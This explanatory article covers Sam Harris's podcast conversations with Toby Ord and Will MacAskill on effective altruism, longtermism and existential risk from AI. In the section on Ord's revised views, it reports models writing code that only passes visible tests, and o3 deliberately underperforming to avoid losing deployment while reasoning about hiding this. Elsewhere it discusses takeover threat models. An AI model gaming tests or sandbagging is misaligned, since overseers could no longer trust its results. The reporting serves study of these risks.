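# Sam Harris on existential risk and longtermism with Toby Ord and Will MacAskill

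## Sam Harris, his two guests and the ideas they discuss

Sam Harris is an American writer and neuroscientist who hosts the podcast Making Sense. Between 2016 and 2026 he recorded six conversations with two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, about how to do good and about dangers that could end civilisation. Ord and MacAskill helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Harris became one of its most effective advocates and, after 2022, a critic of parts of it.

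Harris has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA. He has written five New York Times bestsellers and runs Waking Up, a meditation app on which he also publishes conversations about ethics. Ord worked first on global poverty and then on the risks of human extinction, the subject of his book *The Precipice*. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in December 2009 (University of Oxford, *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*, 2022). Its members take the 10% Pledge, a promise to donate at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill, an associate professor of moral philosophy, also co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His books include *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe the Future*.

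### Five terms

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and the movement that has grown up around it. Effective altruists typically compare what it costs to do good in different ways. In StationLM's transcript of *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), MacAskill tells Harris that about $5,000 given to the best global health charities saves a child's life in a poor country. He adds that in the United States the same sum buys one person roughly an extra month of life.

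Consequentialism is the family of ethical theories that judge acts, rules or dispositions by their consequences. If a murderer asks where the intended victim is hiding, a consequentialist decides whether to lie by considering the lie's likely effects, and gives no separate weight to a duty of honesty. People can support effective altruism without being consequentialists, since most moral theories allow that saving more people is better than saving fewer, other things being equal.

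Expected value is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 10 lives. A second project that is certain to save five people has an expected value of five lives, so the calculation favours the first, even though it will fail 99 times in 100. Harris and MacAskill spend some time discussing whether to trust the calculation when the probability is tiny and the possible benefit is enormous.

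An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an irreversible collapse that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Covid-19 killed millions of people but was far less severe than this, whereas an engineered virus that killed everyone would qualify.

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority of our time (the weak form) or the overriding one (the strong form). A weak longtermist might divide a donation between malaria nets and research meant to protect people living centuries from now, while a strong longtermist would give all of it to the research if that did more for the long-term future.

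Concern about existential risk does not require longtermism, though the two are easy to confuse because many longtermists work on existential risk. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to want to prevent it. In 2016, Harris ranked AI among the gravest dangers without holding any view about the far future.

### Harris's 2016 argument about AI

In June 2016, two months before MacAskill first came on the podcast, Harris gave a TEDSummit talk called *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). He began by describing two possible futures as doors. Behind the first, humanity permanently stops improving its computers. Harris argued that people want what computers provide so much that only a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could make this happen. Behind the second, people keep improving computers until the machines are smarter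 than their makers and begin to improve themselves. Harris said this might lead to an "intelligence explosion", a phrase he took from the mathematician I. J. Good.

To anyone who doubted that the second door leads to superintelligence, Harris put three assumptions and asked which of them was wrong.

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Harris thought this was more than an assumption. Computers already beat people at narrow tasks, and the brain, which consists of atoms, shows that matter can support general intelligence, meaning the ability to think flexibly across many domains.
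2. People will go on improving their machines. Intelligence is the source of everything we value, or else we need it to protect what we value, and there are diseases to cure. The speed of progress does not matter to this step, since any progress at all, continued for long enough, arrives at the same place.
3. Humans do not stand at or near the summit of intelligence. Harris asked the audience to picture a line with a chicken at one point, an ordinary person further on, and the mathematician John von Neumann a little beyond. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that the line runs on much further, into regions that a smarter machine could explore and people cannot imagine.

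He supported the third assumption with a calculation based only on speed. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of Stanford or MIT researchers would do a million weeks of thinking, or roughly 20,000 years, in one week. The arithmetic is right, but he assumes that faster circuits speed up thought by the same factor, and he leaves out laboratory experiments and other slow work that even a very fast thinker has to wait for.

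The three assumptions support the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but Harris needed a further argument to show that it will be dangerous. He worried that machines would become so competent that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us", though he did not expect them to turn malevolent. People bear ants no ill will, he observed, but still wipe them out when a building has to go up. The comparison makes it plausible that a powerful and indifferent agent could do terrible harm, but gives no reason to expect that its goals will diverge from ours. On that point Harris relied mainly on ignorance, arguing that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a system safely and that there may be only one chance to set it up correctly. A critic can accept all three assumptions and still reject the alarm by arguing that safe design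 will keep pace with capability.

Harris also answered two reassurances about superintelligence. Some researchers said that it was 50 or 100 years away. Harris called this a non sequitur, because we don't know how long the preparations will take. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that people should feel some urgency if aliens announced that they would land in 50 years. Others expected machines to share human values because people would connect the machines to their own brains. Harris replied that a standalone superintelligence is probably easier to build than one that requires a completed neuroscience, and that competitors in a race will do the easier thing first.

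Harris thought that even a machine under human control could cause trouble. He imagined a system that does exactly what its makers intend and so ends most human labour. Under present economic arrangements, a few owners might become trillionaires while others starved, and a rival state that heard of the system might go to war before its owner could use it. He calculated that a six-month lead would amount to a lead of 500,000 years. He offered no solution beyond more thought and something like a Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and align AI with human interests.

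Harris's argument never depends on the number of people who might live in the distant future, or on the value of what they might achieve. He describes the victims as "us". He mentions grandchildren and their grandchildren once, early in the talk, when he tells the audience that they would not enjoy hearing that their descendants would starve in a famine, and asks why death by AI seems fun by comparison. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, Davey (2016) also summarised the case without mentioning future generations, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The argument leaves the date open, so the people at risk could be remote descendants, but Harris discusses a horizon of 50 to 100 years, within the lifetime of many in his audience or of their children.

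### The conversations

Ord and MacAskill gave a different set of reasons on the podcast. The list below gives the six conversations with them and two related episodes, with dates from Harris's site.

- 29 August 2016, episode 44, *Being Good and Doing Good*: MacAskill's first appearance. His own notice, *Will MacAskill on the Waking Up podcast with Sam Harris* (2016), lists effective altruism, moral illusions and existential risk among the topics.
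- 23 June 2020, episode 208, *Existential Risk*: Ord discusses *The Precipice*, in which he ranks AI as the largest existential risk. The published list of topics runs from asteroids to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and does not name AI.
- 14 December 2020, episode 228, *Doing Good*: MacAskill on how to choose causes and how much to give over a lifetime.
- 24 December 2021, episode 271, *Earning to Give*: Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on taking highly paid work in order to donate much of the income.
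- 14 August 2022, episode 292, *How Much Does the Future Matter?*: MacAskill on *What We Owe the Future*, his book in defence of longtermism.
- 15 November 2022, episode 303, *The Fall of Sam Bankman-Fried*: Harris, alone, on the collapse of FTX and what it meant for effective altruism.
- 1 April 2024, episode 361, *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*: MacAskill on the fraud at FTX, its effect on the movement and on himself, and AI risk.
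- 30 March 2026, episode 467, *EA, AI, and the End of Work*: MacAskill on the movement's recovery, the intelligence explosion and the concentration of power through AI.

"Doing Good" dates from 2020, as listed on Harris's site, since he looks forward to 2021 in his introduction. The episode list in EA Forum's *Sam Harris* incorrectly puts it in December 2021. Harris first recorded the conversation for the Waking Up app, which may be why MacAskill guessed in 2026 that he was making his fourth appearance on the main podcast, when it was his fifth.

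Neither guest appears again in Podfriend's list, *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, which runs to 29 May 2026, or in the Making Sense feed for 9 October to 3 November 2026. Neither source covers June to early October. Harris has continued to explore these subjects with other guests, discussing effective altruism with Michael Plant and David Edmonds in December 2025 and the race to build artificial general intelligence with the journalist Kevin Roose in October 2026.

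### Harris's pledge and its effect on listeners

Harris began giving monthly to the Against Malaria Foundation after the first of these episodes, his 2016 conversation with MacAskill. In September 2020 he took the 10% Pledge, in his case a tenth of his pre-tax income. He also joined Founders Pledge, a similar scheme for entrepreneurs, and committed Waking Up to giving away at least 10% of its profits. He announced all this in his introduction to "Doing Good", which he placed outside the podcast's paywall. According to the *Sam Harris and Will MacAskill podcast transcript*, he had come to disagree with the many people who think it more virtuous to give anonymously, partly because he had just learned that a few passing remarks of his had led listeners to give over $500,000 to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. GiveWell expected as much again over the following year.

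The case for giving in that episode begins with an objection Harris often hears from rich people, that they made their own money and owe nobody anything. MacAskill disputed the premise, because income depends so much on where a person is born. He then described the philosopher Peter Singer's thought experiment, in which someone in a good suit passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. MacAskill argued that the person has a duty to save the child even if they bought the suit with honestly earned money. Harris agreed that anyone who walked on to spare the suit would be a moral monster, and added that modern information has made people aware of a great many similar emergencies. Both men preferred to describe giving as an opportunity. MacAskill said that anyone who carried a child out of a burning house would remember it for life, and that a donor in a rich country can do as much every year.

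Harris said in passing that distance in time, like distance in space, is a poor reason to care less about someone. But the argument relies on examples of people alive now.

Aaron Gertler, whose job was to help people get involved in effective altruism, made the first careful estimate of the effect on listeners. In *The most successful EA podcast of all time*, Gertler (2021) reported that Giving What We Can attributed over 600 pledges, and about 600 more trial pledges, in part to the 2016 and December 2020 episodes. These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. About 800 people cited a podcast on the sign-up form, but only 123 said which one, and 107 of those named Harris's. Giving What We Can assumed a similar share among the rest. People also ticked 1.8 sources on average, so some of the credit belongs to other sources, such as books and friends. Even so, the gap between Harris and other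 hosts is wide. Tim Ferriss, who has a larger audience, accounted for eight referrals after interviewing MacAskill, although the form did not ask about podcasts until more than a year after that episode.

MacAskill has since given Harris two totals. In April 2024 he credited the podcast with over 1,000 pledges, worth $300 million, and in March 2026 he spoke of 1,200 pledges and over $30 million. The larger sum is money pledged, which members will donate over their working lives if they keep their word, and the smaller is money already donated. In 2022 Giving What We Can's members as a whole had donated more than $250 million and pledged $2.5 billion, which is about the same ratio. The $300 million is also plausible because it comes to about $300,000 a pledge, or a tenth of a $75,000 salary for 40 years.

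The $30 million is the better measure of what the podcast has done so far. At $5,000 a life, it would have saved about 6,000 people if all of it had gone to the best global health charities, which fits MacAskill's "thousands of lives". Some of it will have gone elsewhere, since members choose their own causes and some give to animal welfare or to reducing existential risk. MacAskill's wording in 2026 was also looser than Gertler's, because he counted pledges from people who follow the podcast, some of whom might have pledged anyway. By his count, they make up about a tenth of the 11,476 members Giving What We Can reports in *A powerful community of effective givers*.

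Harris told MacAskill in 2026 that the pledge was the biggest change effective altruism had made in his life. He said that because he had already promised the money, it no longer felt like his when it came in, and giving it away became fun. If Gertler's estimate is right, about half of the 1,200 pledges came before Harris and MacAskill had discussed *What We Owe the Future* on the podcast.

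## Toby Ord's case that AI is the largest existential risk

In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord argued that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. Nuclear weapons gave people the means to destroy their own future, and newer technologies have added to the danger. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord traced the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan (this Harris is Keiran, the show's producer). Sagan called the present a "Time of Perils", and Ord calls it the Precipice. Ord thinks people have yet to accept the responsibilities that come with advanced technology, but he does not want them to give it up.

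Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He expects this period of high risk to be short because humanity can't sustain such a risk for long. If every century carried the same risk, humanity would have about a 48% chance of surviving four centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. On Clearer Thinking, another podcast, Ord said that humanity has existed for at least 200,000 years and that the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion more.

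### The estimates

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All existential risks | about 1 in 6 |
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks | about 1 in 10,000 |

Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want, accounts for about 60% of Ord's total estimate of existential risk (10% out of 16.7%). Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and from human-made dangers that Ord groups together or that nobody has foreseen. If the risks are independent, removing AI would cut the total from 1 in 6 to about 7%. Ord worries about war more than his low figure for nuclear war suggests. He thinks conflict between great powers adds more than a percentage point to the total by making other catastrophes more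 likely.

Ord bases his estimate of natural risks on how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, which is about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. At 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37%, which makes our survival not very surprising. Ord takes 1 in 2,000 as a rough upper limit, and his own estimate is lower. The reasoning also covers natural hazards that nobody has discovered, since our ancestors survived those too. It works less well for natural pandemics, because the danger may have changed. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that modern life has made people less safe from disease in some ways, while medicine and quarantine have made them safer in others.

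Nobody can estimate the risk from AI in this way, because no society has ever lived with machines more intelligent than itself. Ord judges that there is a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity will then lose control of its future. He multiplies these to get a 10% risk.

He took the first number from the general opinion of AI researchers, though their answers depended heavily on the question. In one survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, but when asked about occupations instead, they gave even odds by 2138. For the second number, Ord relied on an analogy. Humans control their own future, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, because humans are better at thinking, communicating and working together. A machine that surpassed us in those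 abilities could put us in the orangutans' position. The analogy is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't enough to determine whether the chance is 20%, 2% or 60%.

### Harris and Ord in June 2020

In his 2016 TED talk, Harris called a disaster caused by superintelligence likely but did not estimate its probability. Ord had an estimate, but it is hard to tell how much of their podcast conversation, "Existential Risk", concerned AI. A machine-made summary lists advanced AI among the human-made dangers, along with nuclear war and engineered pathogens. If the summary is accurate, AI did come up, though the official list of topics omits it. The summary gives separate probabilities for an asteroid large enough to cause extinction (about 1 in a million) and exploding stars (1 in a billion), but only a combined 1 in 6 for all human-made dangers.

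Making Sense (2023) later included Ord's survey of the threats in a compilation about nuclear war and described his 1 in 6 estimate as the chance of "witnessing the downfall of our species". Ord's estimate also covers existential risks other than extinction.

Ord and Harris discussed why people neglect such dangers. Ord argued that we care too little about people who will live long after us, just as we care too little about people who are far away. The two cases differ in that extinction would prevent future people from existing, whereas a child in another country exists whatever a donor decides.

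Ord also argued that human survival might matter on a cosmic scale. If humans are the only beings in the universe capable of moral reasoning, nobody else could make discoveries, create things or right wrongs in their place. This argument weakens if there is intelligent life elsewhere.

Someone who judged acts only by their consequences could draw alarming conclusions from this, such as that many people today should be sacrificed to reduce the risk slightly. Harris's list of topics includes "possible blindspots in consequentialism", but neither the list nor the summary identifies them. Ord also appealed to a partnership between generations, an idea that doesn't depend on adding up consequences. On this view, people owe it to their ancestors as well as their descendants to pass on what they inherited.

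### Missing happiness and actual suffering

The philosopher Derek Parfit, Ord's thesis adviser, asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, while extinction would prevent all the lives that might follow.

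One reply is that nobody would be there to miss those lives, whereas agony is bad for the person in it. On this view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who are alive. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 8 million expected deaths. But if the reply is right, we lose Parfit's reason for thinking extinction is so much worse than a war that kills nearly everyone.

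Harris has raised a separate asymmetry between the intensity of pain and pleasure. In StationLM's transcript of his March 2026 conversation with MacAskill, he says that "the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good". This matters even to someone who counts future lives in full. Suppose the future holds three units of happiness for every unit of suffering. That future is worth having if both count equally, but if each unit of suffering counts four times as much, extinction would prevent more harm than good. With ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering, the future would be worth having even with that weighting. The case for survival therefore depends on how good the future is likely to be. Giving extra weight to suffering also makes it more important to avoid a permanent dystopia, which might be much worse than extinction.

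Harris did not conclude that survival matters less, because he said in the same passage that failing to bring about possible goods is also a loss, and that some people think it the greater one. MacAskill agreed that it is a loss. He accepted that preventing suffering often helps people today more than improving good lives does, but called this a contingent fact. He asked Harris to imagine a society in which nobody experienced love, and said that we would think it impoverished. This example suggests that lacking a good can make an actual life worse, but it does not show that it is bad for a good life never to begin, which Parfit's comparison requires.

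### Fodor's criticism of the numbers

Even someone who shares Ord's view of the future can doubt that AI deserves to come first. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, agreed that AI able to outperform humans at essentially everything is about as likely as not within a century. But he thought three more things had to happen before it caused an existential catastrophe. The AI must gain the power to dominate humanity, it must have a reason to do so, and it must then either kill everyone or keep control for good. Fodor gave each of these a 10% chance, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

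0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

That is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate, entirely because Fodor thinks the chance of disaster once such an AI exists is 1 in 1,000, while Ord thinks it is 1 in 5.

Fodor argued that intelligence alone does not bring power. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained a large share of the world's power. Fodor replied that they mostly took over existing organisations by winning loyalty and scheming, which might be hard for a machine without a body. He also thought Ord had assumed an AI trained by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as possible. Such a system might seize resources and resist correction, but an AI might instead settle for what is good enough, as people often do. An AI that did take over might also change its goals later, so its rule need not be permanent.

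The argument about motive is the strongest of these. The argument about permanence is weak, because a system able and motivated to take control would usually be able and motivated to keep it, and a change in its goals would not necessarily favour humans. Fodor's result also depends heavily on his three guesses. If each were 50% instead of 10%, the risk would be about 6%, close to Ord's figure.

Fodor disputed the estimate for engineered pandemics too. Starting from a minimum viable population of roughly 7,000, he calculated that a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to cause extinction. Even Zaire ebolavirus, the deadliest readily transmissible infection he knew of, kills about 90% of those it infects. He multiplied the probabilities of five unlikely steps and got a risk of 2 in a million. Ord gives a much higher figure because natural diseases evolve to spread, whereas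 someone who designs a weapon may be trying to kill everyone.

In the book, Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. He added that a sceptic who put the AI risk at 1 in 100 would not be so far from his view, because it takes little evidence to move between the two estimates, and that either would make AI a global priority. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the risk is 3% or 5%, but Fodor's estimate is more than two orders of magnitude lower than Ord's. If Fodor is right about AI and Ord is right about everything else, AI ranks below nuclear war and climate change.

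Fodor also complained that readers could not check Ord's numbers, because Ord said they drew on more than the book's chapters. Fodor's method is easier to follow, but his 10% figures are also judgements, and he asked readers not to take them very seriously.

### How Ord has revised the picture

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the largest risks. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last US–Russian arms treaty and a collapse in funding for arms control work. The news on pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous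 record of ten, but risky experiments on pathogens continued and language models might help people misuse biology.

His account of AI had changed more. When he wrote the book, the leading systems learned to win games through reinforcement learning, and he based his main scenario on agents of that kind. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which imitate human writing and need not pursue goals at all. Ord accepted that his old scenario did not directly apply to them, which partly concedes Fodor's point about motive. Language models had also been trained on vast amounts of writing about right and wrong, so the difficulty was now "about making them care". But the world's largest companies had begun to race one another, and Ord feared that they would neglect safety to win.

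The reassurance about goals did not last. In Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a machine-generated transcript of an interview from that November, Ord explained that companies had begun to train language models with reinforcement learning again, especially for mathematics and programming, and that the models had become more like agents. Some wrote programs that did nothing except pass the tests the models could see. In experiments by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately did badly after learning that a high score would stop its deployment, and its written reasoning mentioned hiding this from the examiners. In his book, Ord had called AI the most speculative of the major risks. He now said it was "certainly less speculative", but insisted that the able researchers who think the danger is overblown deserve respect.

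In July 2026 Wiblin (2026) asked Ord whether self-improving AI systems would set off an intelligence explosion. Ord thought it unlikely but credible. Besides programming, research requires strategic decisions and new ideas, and he saw little evidence that AI could supply either. He also thought that today's gradual version, in which people and AI systems work side by side, seemed somewhat safer than the older scenario of a program rewriting itself overnight, because people can watch the process and correct mistakes.

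Even a temporary acceleration worried him, for four reasons he sets out in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*:

- Capabilities may improve faster than the research and regulation that keep them under control.
- A misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass on its own goals.
- Society may miss the intermediate stages at which it would normally learn from smaller accidents.
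- The first company to speed up could gain a much larger lead, which encourages racing and concentrates power.

Ord now gives even odds that transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of scientific progress, will arrive by 2038. In 2020 he gave roughly even odds of machines more intelligent than humanity within a century. The two definitions differ a little, but the old calculation needs updating. If the chance of such machines this century were 90%, and the chance of then losing control were still 20%, the risk would be 18%. It would stay at 10% only if the chance of losing control had fallen to about 11%.

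Ord told Wiblin that he wants a moratorium on superintelligence that lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He prefers this to a pause, after which development would resume automatically. He also thinks people give up too quickly on the problem of verifying an agreement between the United States and China. He pointed out that during the Cold War, the Americans and Soviets sawed bombers in half and pulled the pieces apart on the runway, so that the other side could see from its spy planes that the bombers would never fly again.

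## Will MacAskill on the long-term future, and Harris's doubts

William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, two years after *The Precipice*. While Ord had mainly asked how humanity might destroy its future, MacAskill asked what people today owe to future generations. His argument has three premises.

1. Future people matter. If someone buries toxic waste carelessly and it poisons a child, the harm is as bad in 2226 as it would be next year.
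2. There may be very many of them. Humanity could last far longer than it has so far, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.
3. We can affect how their lives go. People today can make extinction less likely, and they can influence the values and institutions that later generations inherit.

The longtermist case against extinction, like Parfit's comparison of nuclear wars, needs a stronger version of the first premise, namely that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. MacAskill defends this version in the book. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a good fertility programme might add 10% to the world's population, or nearly a billion people, whereas extinction would prevent trillions upon trillions of lives. Anyone who thinks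 extra happy lives are good should therefore care far more about survival than about the birth rate.

If extra lives always add value, as the stronger version claims, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living must be better than 10 trillion people living in bliss. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill accepts it as the least bad option, because every theory about when it is good to create people has some implication that seems wrong. Cowen instead thinks that adding up welfare works for questions such as rent control but fails for questions about the whole future. MacAskill asked whether it stops working at a thousand lives, a million or a billion, since nothing seems to change in kind along the way. That is a fair challenge, but anyone who can't accept the repugnant conclusion still has a reason to doubt that extra lives always add value.

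The third premise is about cause and effect, and the effects of most good deeds fade or turn out differently than intended. MacAskill gave Cowen the example of ScotsCare, a London charity founded in the early 17th century to help poor Scottish migrants. Four centuries later, it still helps Scots in one of the richest cities in Britain. He concluded that people who try to help the future should choose flexible aims. Extinction is different because nobody can reverse it. Value lock-in is also different because one set of values or one ruling group becomes entrenched for a very long time, perhaps permanently.

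### Lock-in, AI and future people in episode 292

Harris's page for the August 2022 episode lists value lock-in, the risk of unaligned AI and why it is hard to care about future people. A machine-made summary outlines what the two men said about each. MacAskill feared that advanced AI could keep a totalitarian regime in power indefinitely. To prevent this, he was willing to lock in a few principles, including open debate, tolerance and limits on power. People who keep those principles can still change their minds about almost everything else. On unaligned AI, he wanted developers to treat safety as bridge engineers do, as part of the job from the start.

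He thought people find it hard to care about the future because moral feelings evolved in small communities and respond weakly to strangers who do not exist yet. He also argued that the future gives meaning to the present, since people who began cathedrals, or who do science now, contribute to projects that others finish. The conversation also touched on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that much of what we do would lose its point if humanity had no future. This is a reason to want a future regardless of how many people will live in it. Politics is also an obstacle, because politicians answer to voters and future people can't vote. MacAskill considered citizens' assemblies and an official who would speak for later generations.

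### Harris's objection and the weak form

Harris stated his main objection in the April 2024 Making Sense episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*. He worried that longtermism can seem to "devalue the opportunity to alleviate present harms", because the interests of a billion people who are suffering now look tiny beside those of the trillions who may exist later. Suppose, for example, that the future could hold 10 trillion people. A project that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would then have an expected value of a billion lives. If the future could hold 1,000 trillion people, a cut of 1 in a million would have the same expected value.

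MacAskill replied that the book defends only weak longtermism, the view that the long-term future is one moral priority among others. He proposed that rich countries spend at least 1% of their resources on issues that distinctively affect future generations, up from close to nothing now. He added that even someone who cares only about the long term should not dismiss a present catastrophe for the sake of an enormous distant good, because that way of thinking has a poor track record.

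The objection doesn't apply to the weak form as a policy. A government that spends 1% on future generations has 99% left for everyone else, and some of the 1%, such as money for pandemic defences, would also protect people alive today. The sum is not trivial, since nearly all rich countries spend less than that on foreign aid.

As a theory, longtermism avoids this objection only if there is some limit on multiplying the value of the future by the probability of affecting it. MacAskill told Cowen in 2022 that "almost all value is in the future", and anyone who believes this must explain why the right share of resources to devote to it could be anywhere near 1%. MacAskill's first explanation is that he is unsure which moral theory is true, so he gives weight to several and looks for a compromise. He also distrusts expected value when the probability is tiny and the payoff enormous. By that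 calculation, even a one in a trillion chance that God offers infinite rewards would outweigh everything else, and MacAskill declines to follow it that far.

Neither explanation is enough. A compromise between theories protects the present only if each theory's influence is limited. If we instead multiply the stakes under each theory by the chance that it is true, the theory that counts trillions of future lives again outweighs the others. Distrusting tiny probabilities gives little protection where the risk is as large as Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI.

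MacAskill has since worked on another limit, which he discussed with Wiblin (2026) in February. On his "saturation view", variety is valuable in itself, and each additional copy of the same kind of life adds less value. If he is right, a future with ten times as many people would not necessarily be ten times as valuable. The same discount would be hard to accept for suffering, because the billionth person in agony suffers as much as the first.

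Effective altruists continue to fund work that helps people alive today. In StationLM's transcript of the March 2026 episode, MacAskill says most of the philanthropic money they direct still goes to global health.

### MacAskill's change of mind about AI

In the same 2024 conversation, MacAskill accepted a different criticism, which some effective altruists had made since the book's publication. They expected advanced AI within a decade or two and said he misunderstood how near the danger was. They also thought the risk was so great that the eight billion people now alive were reason enough to act, without invoking future generations. MacAskill told Harris that events had increasingly vindicated them, and that he was much more worried about the next five to ten years than he had been when he wrote the book.

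The critics' argument resembles the one Harris made in his 2016 TED talk. Their argument also weakens his objection to longtermism where AI is concerned, because the same disaster threatens both present and future people.

Longtermism still affects which outcomes matter most. A dictatorship that lasts ten thousand years is not much worse for people now alive than one that lasts a century, but it is far worse for everyone born later.

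Harris asked whether MacAskill worried more about unaligned AI or about people misusing it. MacAskill said both, but he was optimistic about alignment. He thought it would very probably turn out to be easy, or a big effort would solve it, or people would notice they had not solved it and use regulation to hold AI back until they had. He still wanted much more work on the problem.

MacAskill was alarmed by how fast technology might advance. He asked Harris to imagine the next five centuries of technology arriving in three years. New weapons of mass destruction would appear, and an automated army and police force could give one person all military power. People would have to decide what rights to give machines that might have moral status. An intelligence explosion would cause this acceleration, and trillions of artificial scientists might soon afterward be working in every other field too.

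### A century in a decade

By 2025 MacAskill was working on this full-time at Forethought, a research organisation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a more modest scenario, with at least a century of technological progress in a decade. That would be at least a tenfold acceleration, compared with nearly 170-fold in the version he gave Harris.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. At that pace, about three months would pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought he and his colleagues would probably have acted more aggressively with 24 hours instead of 13 days.

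The danger arises because some things would speed up much more than others. Mathematics might advance quickly, but new drugs would still need human trials, and a full trial of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years. MacAskill's version therefore allows for the slow physical work that Harris left out of his 2016 calculation. Human institutions are also slow, and MacAskill expects governments to start relying on AI advice later than companies do. He recommends slowing the explosion, and thinks economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace.

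MacAskill had once been sceptical of such claims, arguing in an earlier article that we were very unlikely to be living at the most important moment in history. He then spent several years comparing forecasts that extrapolate broad historical trends with forecasts based on a detailed understanding of how the thing in question works. He found that the detailed approach did better on Covid, solar power and AI. But he kept no formal score, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, mostly don't share his current views.

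### Concentrated power and viatopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving these problems to a superintelligence that shares our goals, because some will arise too early and the chance to solve others may pass before such a system can help.

MacAskill stresses concentrated power most. Many people who worry about existential risk would accept a great deal of concentration, because fewer actors with dangerous technology means fewer chances of catastrophe. MacAskill told Wiblin that this view is not insane, but he rejects it because any single ruler probably has mistaken values, people who win total power are often cruel, and a dictator whom nobody contradicts is unlikely to improve.

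If governments are going to build superintelligence, MacAskill would rather a coalition of democracies did it than the United States alone. Any one democracy might turn authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance of turning, the chance that all five would turn would be about 1 in 3,000. The real chance would be higher, because the same technology would tempt all five governments at once.

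In the subscriber-only second half of their 2026 conversation, MacAskill and Harris also discussed wealth. According to a machine-generated summary, MacAskill argued that once machines do all the work, income will go only to the owners of capital. He suggested "universal basic resources", such as collective ownership of resources in space.

His larger proposal is viatopia, a society that keeps its options open while people work out what a good future would be. The name means roughly "by way of this place". MacAskill argues that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian, but that a society that only fixes one obvious problem after another could miss a threat to its existence. In a viatopia, people would preserve debate and pluralism and avoid irreversible decisions. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, whose members agreed on a process for making decisions and left room for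 experiment. The proposal develops his suggestion in episode 292 that the best things to lock in are the ones that let people change course. But a country in a race may feel unable to keep its options open because it fears that a rival will close them first.

In case alignment fails, MacAskill also wants developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse, and to pay them for their work or for admitting that they are misaligned. Suppose an AI with its own goals has a 50% chance of taking over a world worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it will cooperate only for more than $500 trillion. If it is risk-averse, as people are, it might settle for far less. However, an AI could not sue a company that broke its promise to pay, and it might suspect that the offer was a test. The plan also requires developers to make the system risk-averse after failing to give it the right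 goals.

### Has AI research begun to automate itself?

In March 2026 MacAskill told Harris that AI could do software tasks that take a person a few hours, and that the length of tasks it could do was doubling every four to six months. At that rate AI would be able to do a week's work in 2027 and a month's in 2028. He said the "really scary point" is when AI automates AI research.

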